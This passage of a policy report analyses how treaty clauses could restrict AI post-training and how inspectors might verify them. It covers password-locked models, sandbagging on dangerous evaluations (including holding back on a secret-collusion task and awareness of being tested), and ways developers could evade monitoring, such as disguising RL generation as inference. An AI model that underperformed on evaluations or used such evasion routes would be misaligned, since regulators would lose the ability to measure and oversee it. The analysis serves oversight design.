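The drawback is vagueness, because someone has to decide what counts as a substantial risk. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter rules on such research, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the policy that quotes him. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt defined, objective criteria for applying the definition.

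For AI training, a drafter could base such criteria on facts known before a run starts. The clause might presume a substantial risk if the training data came from a stronger model, if the practice problems included some that the original model never solved, or if the reward gave detailed credit for intermediate steps. The experiments described earlier suggest that each of these can help a model do things it couldn't do before. The list would be rough, but a developer could check a planned run against it.

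The choice of baseline also matters, because a developer could split the work across several runs if a clause compared each run only with the model just before it. In the synthetic experiments of *Primitives and Paths* (2026), reinforcement learning improved only versions of a model that could already reach some complete solutions. It could produce large gains once training on combined skills had given a model a few of these solutions. A developer could therefore use a first run to produce a few successes, too rare to break the limit, and later runs to make them common, with each run gaining less than 5 percent. The sample clause prevents this by always comparing the result with the original model.

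It also gives the original model four times as many attempts, because a model can fail a problem in the first test and solve it in the second by luck. If both tests allowed 256 attempts, this could happen with an unchanged model up to 25 percent of the time on a given problem. Allowing 1,024 attempts in the first test lowers that maximum to about 8 percent.

The test's most serious gap is case 2. An algorithm that raises only pass@1 does not affect the measure, however much it improves first attempts and however many models people apply it to. This clause is therefore a poor safeguard for someone who believes the main danger is reliability on long research projects, at least if the designated problems are short. If they were whole research tasks, the same algorithm might also raise pass@256, because small gains in reliability add up over many steps.

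### Declared purposes

The purpose test allows refusal training and the medical run because of what they are for. The compute test allows them only because the runs are small, and the novelty test only because the methods are old. This makes the purpose test attractive, but developers choose how to describe their own work.

Article VIII of the agreement by Scher and colleagues lists medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation as specific applications that researchers may pursue. AI research is a science, so a developer could describe a model trained to run machine-learning experiments as a tool for scientific discovery. The article does require that such work not advance general abilities towards superintelligence, but enforcing this means measuring general abilities, which raises the same difficulties as the measured-effect test. Even an honest medical developer could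 advance general abilities, because a model trained to check its reasoning about prescriptions may also start checking its reasoning about mathematics.

A test based on intent can also miss accidents. An international protocol on blinding laser weapons bans those "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. Scher and colleagues point out that this wording isn't meant to prevent anyone from making such a weapon by accident, whereas an agreement about superintelligence must prevent accidental development. AI developers often don't know which abilities a training run will produce, so their intentions are a weaker guide to what they will build than an arms manufacturer's.

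A drafter could replace the stated purpose with a limit on use, such as allowing a company to use the medical model only for checking prescriptions. Inspectors can see where a company runs a model more easily than they can judge the company's motives. The limit works only if the parameters stay private, because anyone who obtained them could use the model for something else.

A rule can also use purpose to exempt research from another test. Under Article IV, officials may make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities they consider safe. These exceptions can allow supervised runs above 10²⁴ FLOP or establish a presumption that officials will approve smaller runs. A vague purpose does less harm in an exemption, because the developer must convince an official before the exemption applies.

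### Lists of approved methods

Like the purpose test, the novelty test forbids the new algorithm while allowing refusal training and the medical run, but it doesn't rely on developers' descriptions of their own work. It also discourages research indirectly, since there is little reason to develop a method that nobody is allowed to use. Unlike MIRI's whitelist, the sample clause covers runs of any size, so even the small experiment in case 2 would be illegal, though it could be hard to detect.

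Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the same gain-of-function policy as replacing a limited list of regulated pathogens with an approach based on the possible consequences of research. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the policy's provision for case-by-case review because no number of lists could cover everything biologists might try.

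That criticism applies differently to a whitelist, which keeps new work illegal until regulators approve it, whereas a list of forbidden methods leaves a new danger legal until they add it. A whitelist's typical error is to block harmless methods. That is the safer error if an unknown method might be dangerous, but it delays a lot of research needlessly if most new methods are minor.

The drafter still has to define what counts as a method. If an entry is just "GRPO", it isn't clear whether that includes the longer version with periodic resets that NVIDIA used for ProRL, or a new way to grade practice problems. If every change to a setting counted as a new method, developers would need permission for routine adjustments. But they could make large changes to the data and rewards without permission if only a new formula for updating the parameters counted.

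Li and Liu's argument about names suggests that each entry should also specify where the training data come from. An entry might read "supervised fine-tuning on human-written text or on the model's own outputs". Distillation from a stronger model would then be off the list unless regulators added it.

A novelty test alone would still allow the long curriculum, because its method is old, so the rule also needs the compute limit. With both tests, and with data sources on the list, the rule forbids the new algorithm, distillation and the long curriculum, requires approval for the known recipe, and allows refusal training and the medical run. Reaching these results doesn't require anyone to decide whether reinforcement learning elicits abilities or adds them. The rule would still forbid some harmless distillation, such as distillation into small customer-service models, so it would need an exemption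 for narrow uses.

### Which answers depend on the evidence

The dispute over what reinforcement learning does changes the answers under only one of the five clauses, the one based on measured effect.

| Case | If reinforcement learning mostly reshapes sampling | If reinforcement learning adds skills |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Known recipe | Allowed | Forbidden if the gain exceeds 5 percent |
| 2. New algorithm | Allowed | Allowed |
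| 3. Distillation | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 4. Long curriculum | Allowed | Forbidden |
| 5. Refusals | Allowed | Allowed |
| 6. Medical task | Allowed | Forbidden if the skill carries over to enough designated problems |

The answer for case 4 changes if reinforcement learning mostly reshapes sampling. A run like this would then rarely turn out as described, because the original model could usually show the apparent new skill within 1,024 attempts. The new algorithm, distillation and training a model to refuse get the same answer either way. The new algorithm leaves pass@256 unchanged by definition, distillation takes its new information from the teacher, and refusal training adds no problem-solving ability.

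The clauses based on method, compute, purpose and novelty give the same answers on either reading, which is a good reason to prefer them if the drafter expects the evidence to keep changing. But the evidence can still weaken the case for those answers. If reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model samples answers it could already produce, a ban on all of it would mainly prevent gains in reliability. That might still be worthwhile for the strongest models, which could complete a research project if they were more reliable, but not for a small model that solves school mathematics.

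*Primitives and Paths* argues that the question of whether reinforcement learning creates new capabilities is ill-posed in the abstract, because the answer depends on what the base model can already do on a given task. If so, no general finding will settle case 1. The same recipe could be legal on one model and illegal on another, and a developer would have to test each model to find out. The four other clauses don't require this testing because they don't depend on what the recipe does.

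### The cost of each error

Any clause will sometimes permit a dangerous advance and sometimes ban harmless work. Suppose the first error costs *D*, the second costs *H*, and a proposed run has a probability *p* of being dangerous. Banning it has the lower expected cost when *pD* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which means when

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *D*)

If permitting a dangerous advance does 1,000 times as much harm as banning a harmless run, a regulator should ban any run with more than about a 0.1 percent chance of being dangerous. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the chance has to exceed 50 percent.

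There are good reasons to think *D* is large for the strongest models. Barnett argues that once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments would have to control even small clusters capable of running it, which might be prohibitively difficult. Not training the model would be far easier. It is also impossible to recall a model's parameters after their release. A harmless project that a regulator wrongly blocks can usually start later, although the delay may do lasting harm to patients who would have benefited in the meantime.

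Nobody knows *D* or *p*, though, and with a large enough guess for *D* the formula would justify banning almost anything. Suppose developers propose 10,000 runs a year, of which 10 are dangerous, and inspectors can't tell which. If *D* is 1,000 times *H*, banning all of them would prevent 10,000 units of harm and cause 9,990 by blocking the harmless runs. A slightly lower guess for *D* would make the ban a mistake.

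Banning harmless work can also make people less safe. If the method test stopped developers from training models to refuse dangerous requests, it would make misuse easier. Similarly, Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that infectious-disease experts fear the policy could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. According to Huxiu, federal agencies halted 40 projects in 2025 over possible gain-of-function concerns, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall told Huxiu's source that the policy is meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious-disease research. The policy is not due to take effect until mid-November 2026, so nobody yet knows how strictly reviewers will apply it.

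A drafter can reduce both errors by making the rule stricter for stronger models. The known recipe in case 1 might need approval on a model near today's frontier but none on a small model from 2023. This doesn't work for the new algorithm in case 2. The researcher may have tested it only on a small model, but others could apply it to the strongest one, so the relevant *D* is the harm it could do on that model. A clause about methods therefore has to be based on what a method would do on the best model available, even though testing this may be illegal.

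### Who has to prove what

Under Article II, a developer that breaks the training limits can't defend itself by showing that its intentions were harmless. Proof is harder under the measured-effect test, because the two sides have access to very different evidence.

Suppose a trained model solves 40 designated problems that the original model failed to solve in the official test. If the regulator must prove extension, it has to show that the original model could not solve them, and the developer can always reply that a better prompt or a different temperature would have produced the answers. If the developer must prove elicitation, it has to find a setting in which the original model solves enough of the 40 within its 1,024 attempts. A developer can do that search and has a strong reason to try hard. It could not use training to find the answers, since that would change the original model.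 Placing the burden on the developer would also give the regulator better information about what the original model could do.

For the other tests, the burden of proof matters most when a case is unclear. A developer that wants the medical exemption knows its own product and could reasonably be required to show that the product is narrow. But researchers accused of inventing a restricted method can't easily prove that an idea tested on a small model would bring no significant gain on a large one, and a rule that required such proof would ban most of machine learning by default. A regulator could require it only when the work had a listed warning sign, such as a large gain that persisted from a small model to a medium one.

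The gain-of-function policy gives institutions most of the work. According to Mondaq, they must check all proposed and ongoing life-sciences research, including work that nobody suspects is risky, and a violation can lead to up to five years of ineligibility for federal funding. Research in a "potential" category may continue after further review of its risks and benefits. A large AI company could probably afford such a system, but a university group with eight chips might abandon a project instead of paying for the review.

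Scher and colleagues include a less burdensome safeguard. Under Article VIII, researchers could ask the Research Controls division whether planned work was legal, and the division would have to answer. The draft sets no deadline for a reply and doesn't require the answers to be binding and public. If they were, later researchers could rely on them, and the vague wording would gradually become more precise.

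*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* calls for strict liability, under which a developer is responsible for crossing a line regardless of intent. Strict liability suits a FLOP limit, since a developer can count its operations and stop, but it suits a ban on discoveries much less well, because a researcher may find a powerful training method while looking for something else. Article IX therefore requires governments to provide secure ways to report and contain inadvertent discoveries. Few people would use them if reporting a discovery meant confessing to an offence, so a drafter who adopts strict liability for training runs should probably protect researchers who promptly report a method they did not set out to find.

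## Checking a training run, and the exemption evaluators need

Whatever clause a drafter chooses, inspectors have to apply it to real training runs. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, inspectors see the code and data of any run above 10²² FLOP before it starts. They can also ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and order a pause if a checkpoint shows worrying abilities. But to tell whether an ability is new, they also need the original model and a reliable way to find out what it can do.

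### Predicting the result of a run

Refusing a run is safer than finding out afterwards that it produced a dangerous model, so a forecast would be valuable. *Primitives and Paths* proposes making one from two measurements of the model before reinforcement learning. Full-solution support is how often the model already produces complete, correct solutions, measured by pass@k at the largest *k* the tester can afford. Atomic primitive coverage is how reliably the model performs each component step when the tester supplies the right starting point and names the operation. For a problem *x*, it is the score on the weakest step:

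*c*(*x*) = min *q*ⱼ

where *q*ⱼ is the model's success rate on step *j*. A model that performs three steps 99, 95 and 20 percent of the time has a coverage of 20 percent, because the third step will spoil most of its attempts.

If both measurements are high, reinforcement learning should mostly make existing solutions more frequent, so pass@1 should rise much more than pass@k at large *k*. If the model knows the steps but rarely completes a solution, training may teach it to combine them, which would count as extension. If both measurements are low, reinforcement learning will probably achieve little until other training supplies the missing skill. If the model solves whole problems but fails on the steps, it has probably used a different method or a shortcut, or memorised the answers, unless the step tests are faulty.

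The paper tests this on strings of five digits. One operation moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Each problem combines two to four operations and uses both kinds. Three small models, of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, received different amounts of fine-tuning and then the same 150 updates of GRPO. The table gives the share of 150 new problems that each model solved within 64 attempts, before and after the reinforcement learning.

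| Fine-tuning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 50% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 18% → 48% | 63% → 99% | 7% → 32% |
| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 89% → 100% | 99% → 100% | 53% → 97% |
| First operation, plus 300 combined examples | 3% → 38% | 2% → 24% | 9% → 55% |

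After learning the two operations separately, all three models performed each one almost perfectly, but none solved any problem that combined them. Reinforcement learning then failed to improve the two Qwen models, because they never produced a complete solution for it to reward. A hundred examples of combined problems were enough to make reinforcement learning work on them.

Gemma was the exception. It solved none of the 150 test problems before reinforcement learning and half of them afterward. According to the training logs, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 practice problems at least once before training began. If it solved each of those six once in 64 attempts, its success rate across the practice set was about 5 in 100,000 attempts. At that rate, the test would have missed the ability completely about 64 percent of the time.

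The models in the last row had seen the second operation only inside combined examples, and they succeeded at most 1 percent of the time when asked to perform it alone. An inspector using the step test would have concluded that they lacked a necessary skill and wrongly predicted no gain. The models sometimes used the operation correctly within a full solution, and reinforcement learning built on those successes. *Primitives and Paths* acknowledges that it has not shown that step scores improve on a forecast made from full solutions alone.

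So the most useful thing an inspector could ask for is the original model's results on the run's own practice problems, with as many attempts at each as the run will make. The draft agreement already gives the inspector the training data, so the inspector could do the sampling independently. Sampling 64 answers of 10,000 tokens to each of 2,000 problems, from a model that uses 37 billion parameters per token, takes about 10²⁰ FLOP, a hundredth of the amount at which a training run needs approval.

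If the original model already solves most of the problems, the run will probably make it more reliable at those and add little else. The run deserves closer attention if the model solves only a few, because training turned rare successes into large gains in several rows of the table. If the model solves none, the inspector should ask why the developer wants to pay for the run. The developer may be relying on a teacher model, a detailed reward or a sequence of easier problems to help the model learn to solve them.

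Nobody has shown that such forecasts work on large models. The digit problems have two known steps and an exact check, whereas a piece of research can be broken down in many ways. The paper also has no principled way to choose the thresholds between high and low. And a forecast made before training can't account for what the model learns along the way, as the model in the rewrite-rule experiment did. For now, a forecast could help inspectors decide which runs to watch closely, but a forecast alone is too weak to justify approving a run.

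### How well evaluators can find hidden abilities

Forecasts and later comparisons both depend on knowing what the original model can do. It is hard to check whether evaluators have found all of its abilities, because usually nobody knows everything the model can do. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by hiding known abilities in models. They trained the models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Then they tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

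Fine-tuning on good example answers worked very well. On tasks with long answers, such as programming, a single example often recovered most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on one subject usually unlocked others too, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password. But when the examples came from a weaker model, the locked model recovered only part of its ability, however many examples the researchers used.

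The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where evaluators can recognise a good answer but can't write one. In each of 50 rounds, the model answered 640 problems, and they fine-tuned it on the best 64 answers. This recovered most of the programming ability. It recovered much less in mathematics, because the locked model imitated a weak model whose answers were rarely good enough to reward. When the locked model wrote random tokens, reinforcement learning recovered nothing.

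Gaps that arise naturally may be harder to close than these. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to perform the task well whenever the password appeared, which may have made the hidden ability unusually easy to recover. Small models that learned the password from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as those that learned it through later fine-tuning. Hofstätter and colleagues later hid abilities with a method meant to resist elicitation, and on a programming task only fine-tuning recovered them.

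Fine-tuning complicates a rule based on attempts because it changes the parameters, so an answer from the fine-tuned copy doesn't prove that the original would have produced it within 1,024 attempts. But one worked example can hardly teach a model to program, so a drafter could define the baseline as what the original model does after fine-tuning on, say, at most ten examples, none taken from the test. This would count a password-locked ability as latent, which seems right, and still exclude anything that takes extensive training to produce.

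### When a low score is reassuring

A low test score shows that risk is limited only if the model could not do better in use. Redwood Research examines when elicitation by training can establish this. A model that underperforms on the test must also underperform on the elicitation tasks, because otherwise the training has no underperformance to correct. The training signal must also penalize the underperformance, and the training must be effective enough to remove it.

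Suppose evaluators have ten dangerous tasks and use five to train the model and five to test it. One of the test tasks is to cooperate secretly with other AI systems. A model that holds back only on that task will do its best on every training task, so training won't correct the holding back. More tasks would help, but dangerous tasks take a lot of work to write.

The training signal may also be wrong. Human graders can't reward an excellent answer they don't recognise as excellent, and human demonstrations may teach the model a method that suits it badly. Redwood Research points out that AI agents on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, ran the scoring program about eight times as often as human experts did, so an agent trained to work like the humans might do worse. In reinforcement learning, a model could also avoid trying its best strategies, so the reward never reinforces them. Supervisors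 could suggest particular strategies and check that the model follows them, if they can think of the right ones.

Redwood Research also doubts how much password experiments can show. Evaluators can confirm they have recovered an ability only if somebody has already seen the model use it, but regulators may worry most about abilities nobody has seen it use.

When it published this analysis, Redwood Research thought that models could not yet hold back so selectively. That may no longer be true. In June 2026, Scher wrote that the field lacks evaluation methods that stay reliable as models become more aware of being tested.

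If evaluators underestimate the original model's abilities, a harmless run looks like extension and the regulator may ban it. Underestimating the trained model is worse, because a real extension then passes unnoticed. The developer benefits when the original looks strong and the trained model looks weak, so it would be sensible to let the developer search for abilities in the original and have the regulator's own evaluators test the trained model.

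### An exemption and its limits

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are the evaluators' best tools, and a research restriction could forbid both. A ban on all reinforcement learning would bind evaluators as well as developers, and so would a list of approved methods that left out the newest ways to elicit abilities. If evaluators could use only prompts, anyone willing to break the law could fine-tune a public model in private and learn what it can do before the regulator does.

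Most evaluation runs are far smaller than the draft agreement's limits. Assuming 1,000 tokens per answer, the 50 rounds of reinforcement learning by Greenblatt and colleagues would have taken about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, far below any limit. But evaluators might need a run as large as a developer's to find out whether training could make a frontier model reliable at long research projects.

The draft agreement lets officials create exceptions for safety evaluations, but the provision leaves three gaps that an evaluator would want filled. It mentions runs above the general limit of 10²⁴ FLOP but not the lower limit on post-training, which would normally apply to evaluators because they work on existing models. It also does not specify what happens to the models they produce. And Article VIII, which restricts research, has no matching exception, so an evaluator who invented a much better elicitation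 method could be doing restricted research unless officials classed the work as Controlled and allowed it under monitoring.

An exemption without limits would make the whole rule easy to evade. European law has a broad exemption for research. Its definition of general-purpose models, as quoted in a guide to AI regulation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, leaves out those used for "research, development or prototyping" before they go on the market. In a rule against advancing capabilities, such wording would exempt nearly everything a frontier laboratory does before a release. A narrower exemption could require each evaluation to name the model, the ability in question and the tests, and could apply only to work the regulator had requested or approved.

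A successful elicitation run leaves behind a more capable copy of the model, which isn't safe just because it was made for an evaluation. The exemption could require evaluators to keep that copy in a monitored facility and delete it once any appeal is over. The draft agreement already forbids inspectors from carrying data or storage devices out of a training facility. The custody rule should also cover the answers the copy wrote, since a developer could train another model on the correct ones and recover much of the deleted copy's capability.

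Publication is harder to settle, because a better elicitation method improves every model whose parameters are public. Evaluators could publish the scores and the number of attempts but keep the method confidential. Scher lists review before publication as one way to verify research restrictions, and cites the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the American government stop the publication of patent applications that affect national security. But secrecy makes evaluations worse if other evaluators can't check or improve on the methods. Greenblatt and colleagues' work would have been less useful if they hadn't released their code. Sharing methods among accredited evaluators would preserve some of that benefit, though a method is more likely to leak when more people know it.

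None of these limits stops a developer from learning which methods work. A laboratory that ran its own evaluations could delete every model, and its staff would still know how to reproduce the results. This is a good reason to give the exemption to organisations that do not train frontier models, or at least to separate a laboratory's evaluators from its training staff.

### Comparing the model before and after

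After the run, inspectors can give both versions of the model the same test. They should fix the number of attempts in advance, because the ranking can reverse as attempts increase, and each side could otherwise pick the number that favors it. *Primitives and Paths* likewise recommends setting thresholds before training, then reporting whether different thresholds would change the classification.

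Luck can affect the result even when each model gets many attempts. The sample clause in the last section gave the original model 1,024 attempts at each problem and the trained one 256, and it capped new solutions at 5 percent of the problems the original had failed. Suppose there are 100 such problems, and the original has a one in 1,000 chance of solving each of them on any attempt. An unchanged copy would solve about 23 of them in 256 new attempts, more than four times the limit. Inspectors can fix this with little compute by rerunning the original on only the newly solved problems. With another 4,000 attempts at each, it would solve about 98 percent of them.

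Tests whose problems have leaked into the training data can mislead in either direction. If the original model saw the answers in pre-training, its baseline is too high, and real extension will look like elicitation. If the answers were in the data for the new run, memorisation will look like extension. Inspectors can search the new data, since developers have to hand it over, but they may know little about an older model's pre-training. New problems that the regulator keeps secret are the best protection, although each use risks exposing them. To catch memorised answers and lucky guesses, *Primitives and Paths* recommends reading a random sample of the successful solutions and reporting how many rest on invalid reasoning.

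The comparison takes modest computation when the problems are short. If the original model attempts each of 500 problems 1,024 times and the trained model attempts each 256 times, the total is about 4.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, under the same assumptions as before about the model and the length of its answers. That is around 3 percent of the earlier estimate for DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. If each attempt is a long agent task of a million tokens, the comparison takes 100 times as much computation, or about three times as much as that training run.

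When no program can check the answers, people have to, and that takes too long. If an expert needs an hour to check each answer, 1,280 attempts at each of 100 research tasks would take 128,000 hours, or about 64 years of full-time work. Evaluators could perhaps check a handful of attempts per task, which is enough to estimate how reliable a model is but not to tell whether it could ever succeed. A regulator therefore can't realistically tell elicitation from extension on such tasks, and a rule that covers them would have to limit reliability instead.

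*Primitives and Paths* describes a technique that could reduce the number of attempts needed for some long tasks. The tester gives the model the first part of a correct solution and measures how often it finishes the rest. If a task has ten independent steps and the model gets each right half the time, it will complete the whole task about once in 1,024 attempts. Given the first five steps, it will finish about once in 32, so a hundred attempts are enough to compare the two versions on the second half. But the method would miss an improvement in choosing the initial plan, because the tester has supplied that plan.

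Governments would also have to trust each other's evaluation results. MIRI lists certifying model evaluations as a verification goal, alongside tracking chips and checking that they are not being used for large-scale training. An inspector has to know that the model on the test machine is the one the developer trained, and that the developer has not trained it to do badly on the test.

### Telling reinforcement learning from ordinary use

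Inspectors would also want to detect undeclared runs. Chip monitoring could help detect pre-training, which needs much faster communication between chips than inference, the ordinary running of a finished model. Article VII of the draft agreement therefore lets officials limit the bandwidth between chips. This approach works poorly for reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of the run writing answers, which is inference.

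Generation's share of the compute depends on the method. By the earlier rule of thumb, training on a token takes about three times as many operations as generating it. If the developer trains on every answer, as in basic GRPO, generation accounts for a quarter of the FLOP. In the method Greenblatt and colleagues used, which kept one answer in ten, it accounts for 77 percent. Generation often takes an even larger share of the time, because a model has to generate tokens one after another, which uses the chips less efficiently than training does.

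A developer could divide the work between two sites. Thousands of chips that officially serve customers would write the answers, and a smaller cluster would do the training. Each training step would send little text between the sites, roughly 20 megabytes for 512 answers of 10,000 tokens each. The updated parameters would then have to be sent back, which is 100 gigabytes for a model with 100 billion parameters at one byte each. A link of 25 gigabits per second would carry them in 32 seconds. To make the transfer take a whole day, inspectors would have to limit the link to about 9 megabits per second, which is slower than many home connections. Even then, a developer could update the model once a day and generate more answers between updates.

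*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay based on about a week of research, is similarly pessimistic about existing prototypes. It concludes that restricting communication might not slow training much. It also considers recomputing a sample of a data centre's outputs to confirm that they came from inference. This might expose a pre-training run disguised as a chatbot service, but not the part of a reinforcement learning run in which the model generates answers, because those answers do come from inference.

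Other signs better distinguish training from ordinary use. A training run may put the same mathematics question to a model 16 times and send every answer to a scoring program, which an ordinary user rarely does. A model's parameters also keep changing during training, while a chatbot's stay fixed for weeks, so inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the approved model and check that the chips still run it. Scher lists restricting chips to approved models as one of his mechanisms, but notes that it is hard to verify from the chips which model they are running. The fingerprint check would also fail if a developer generated all the answers with the unchanged approved model and trained on them elsewhere.

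Measurements of power or memory use cannot distinguish elicitation from extension, because the same GRPO program puts the same load on the chips whether the model is becoming reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve or learning to solve new ones. Chip monitoring can help enforce a limit on computation, and perhaps a ban on unapproved reinforcement learning, but enforcing a rule that depends on the effect of training requires testing the model itself.

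### Verifying restrictions on research

Scher's paper lists 28 ways to check compliance with restrictions on AI research, though some would only help prevent violations. It deliberately leaves open which research an agreement would forbid. The methods most relevant to post-training check quite different things.

| Question for the inspector | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Does a declared run use a new technique? | Review of the training code | Covers only monitored chips |
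| Does the data break the rules? | Review of the training data | Tools to prove which data a model learned from are not ready |
| Are AI systems doing forbidden research? | Automatic screening of prompts and outputs | Users can disguise the work |
| Has a model improved for no declared reason? | Independent evaluations | Nobody can predict well what a declared run should achieve |
| Does a secret project exist? | Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies | Small clusters are very hard to find |

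Scher thinks reviewing training code is especially valuable. A secret project might invent a new method on a few chips, but it would need a large cluster to get the full benefit. If inspectors monitor nearly all large clusters and check every run for unfamiliar techniques, the project can't easily use its method. Automated tools could do most of the reading, which would protect trade secrets, but they would have to be competent and hard to fool.

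Checking training runs works better for pre-training than for post-training. Someone with a new elicitation method and a copy of a strong public model may never need a large cluster, because a smaller, unmonitored cluster could reach the draft agreement's post-training limit within months if the model fits on it. Code review would still catch a large company that openly tried to use the method on its best model.

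Looking for unexplained improvement has a similar problem. If a model's score jumps although nobody has declared a training run, the cause could be a secret run or a better prompt. Scher treats such results as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a violation. Evaluators who had already searched hard for the model's latent abilities would raise fewer false alarms, which is another reason to let them search.

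Scher expects secret projects to be detected mainly through people who know about them. The American securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests similar rewards, along with asylum for informants and their families. At most tens of thousands of people may have the skills to advance frontier AI, so interviewing many of them is conceivable. He also guesses that making the research illegal would cut effort on it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative.

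He warns that governments could abuse some of these powers for surveillance or political repression. That risk is low for a confidential whistleblower channel but high for monitoring software on researchers' computers, and much of the work the software recorded would be legal.

All of this gets harder once AI systems can do most of the research, because a secret project would then need chips but few people who might talk. For this reason, Scher considers hidden data centres the hardest problem. Post-training that makes a model reliable at AI research could bring automated research closer even if it adds no new ability. One preventive measure he mentions would limit code to 5 percent of a new model's training data and require the finished model to score below a threshold on tests of AI research. Evaluators would have to fine-tune the model to check the second condition, and Scher notes that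 they still could not establish an upper limit on what it can do.
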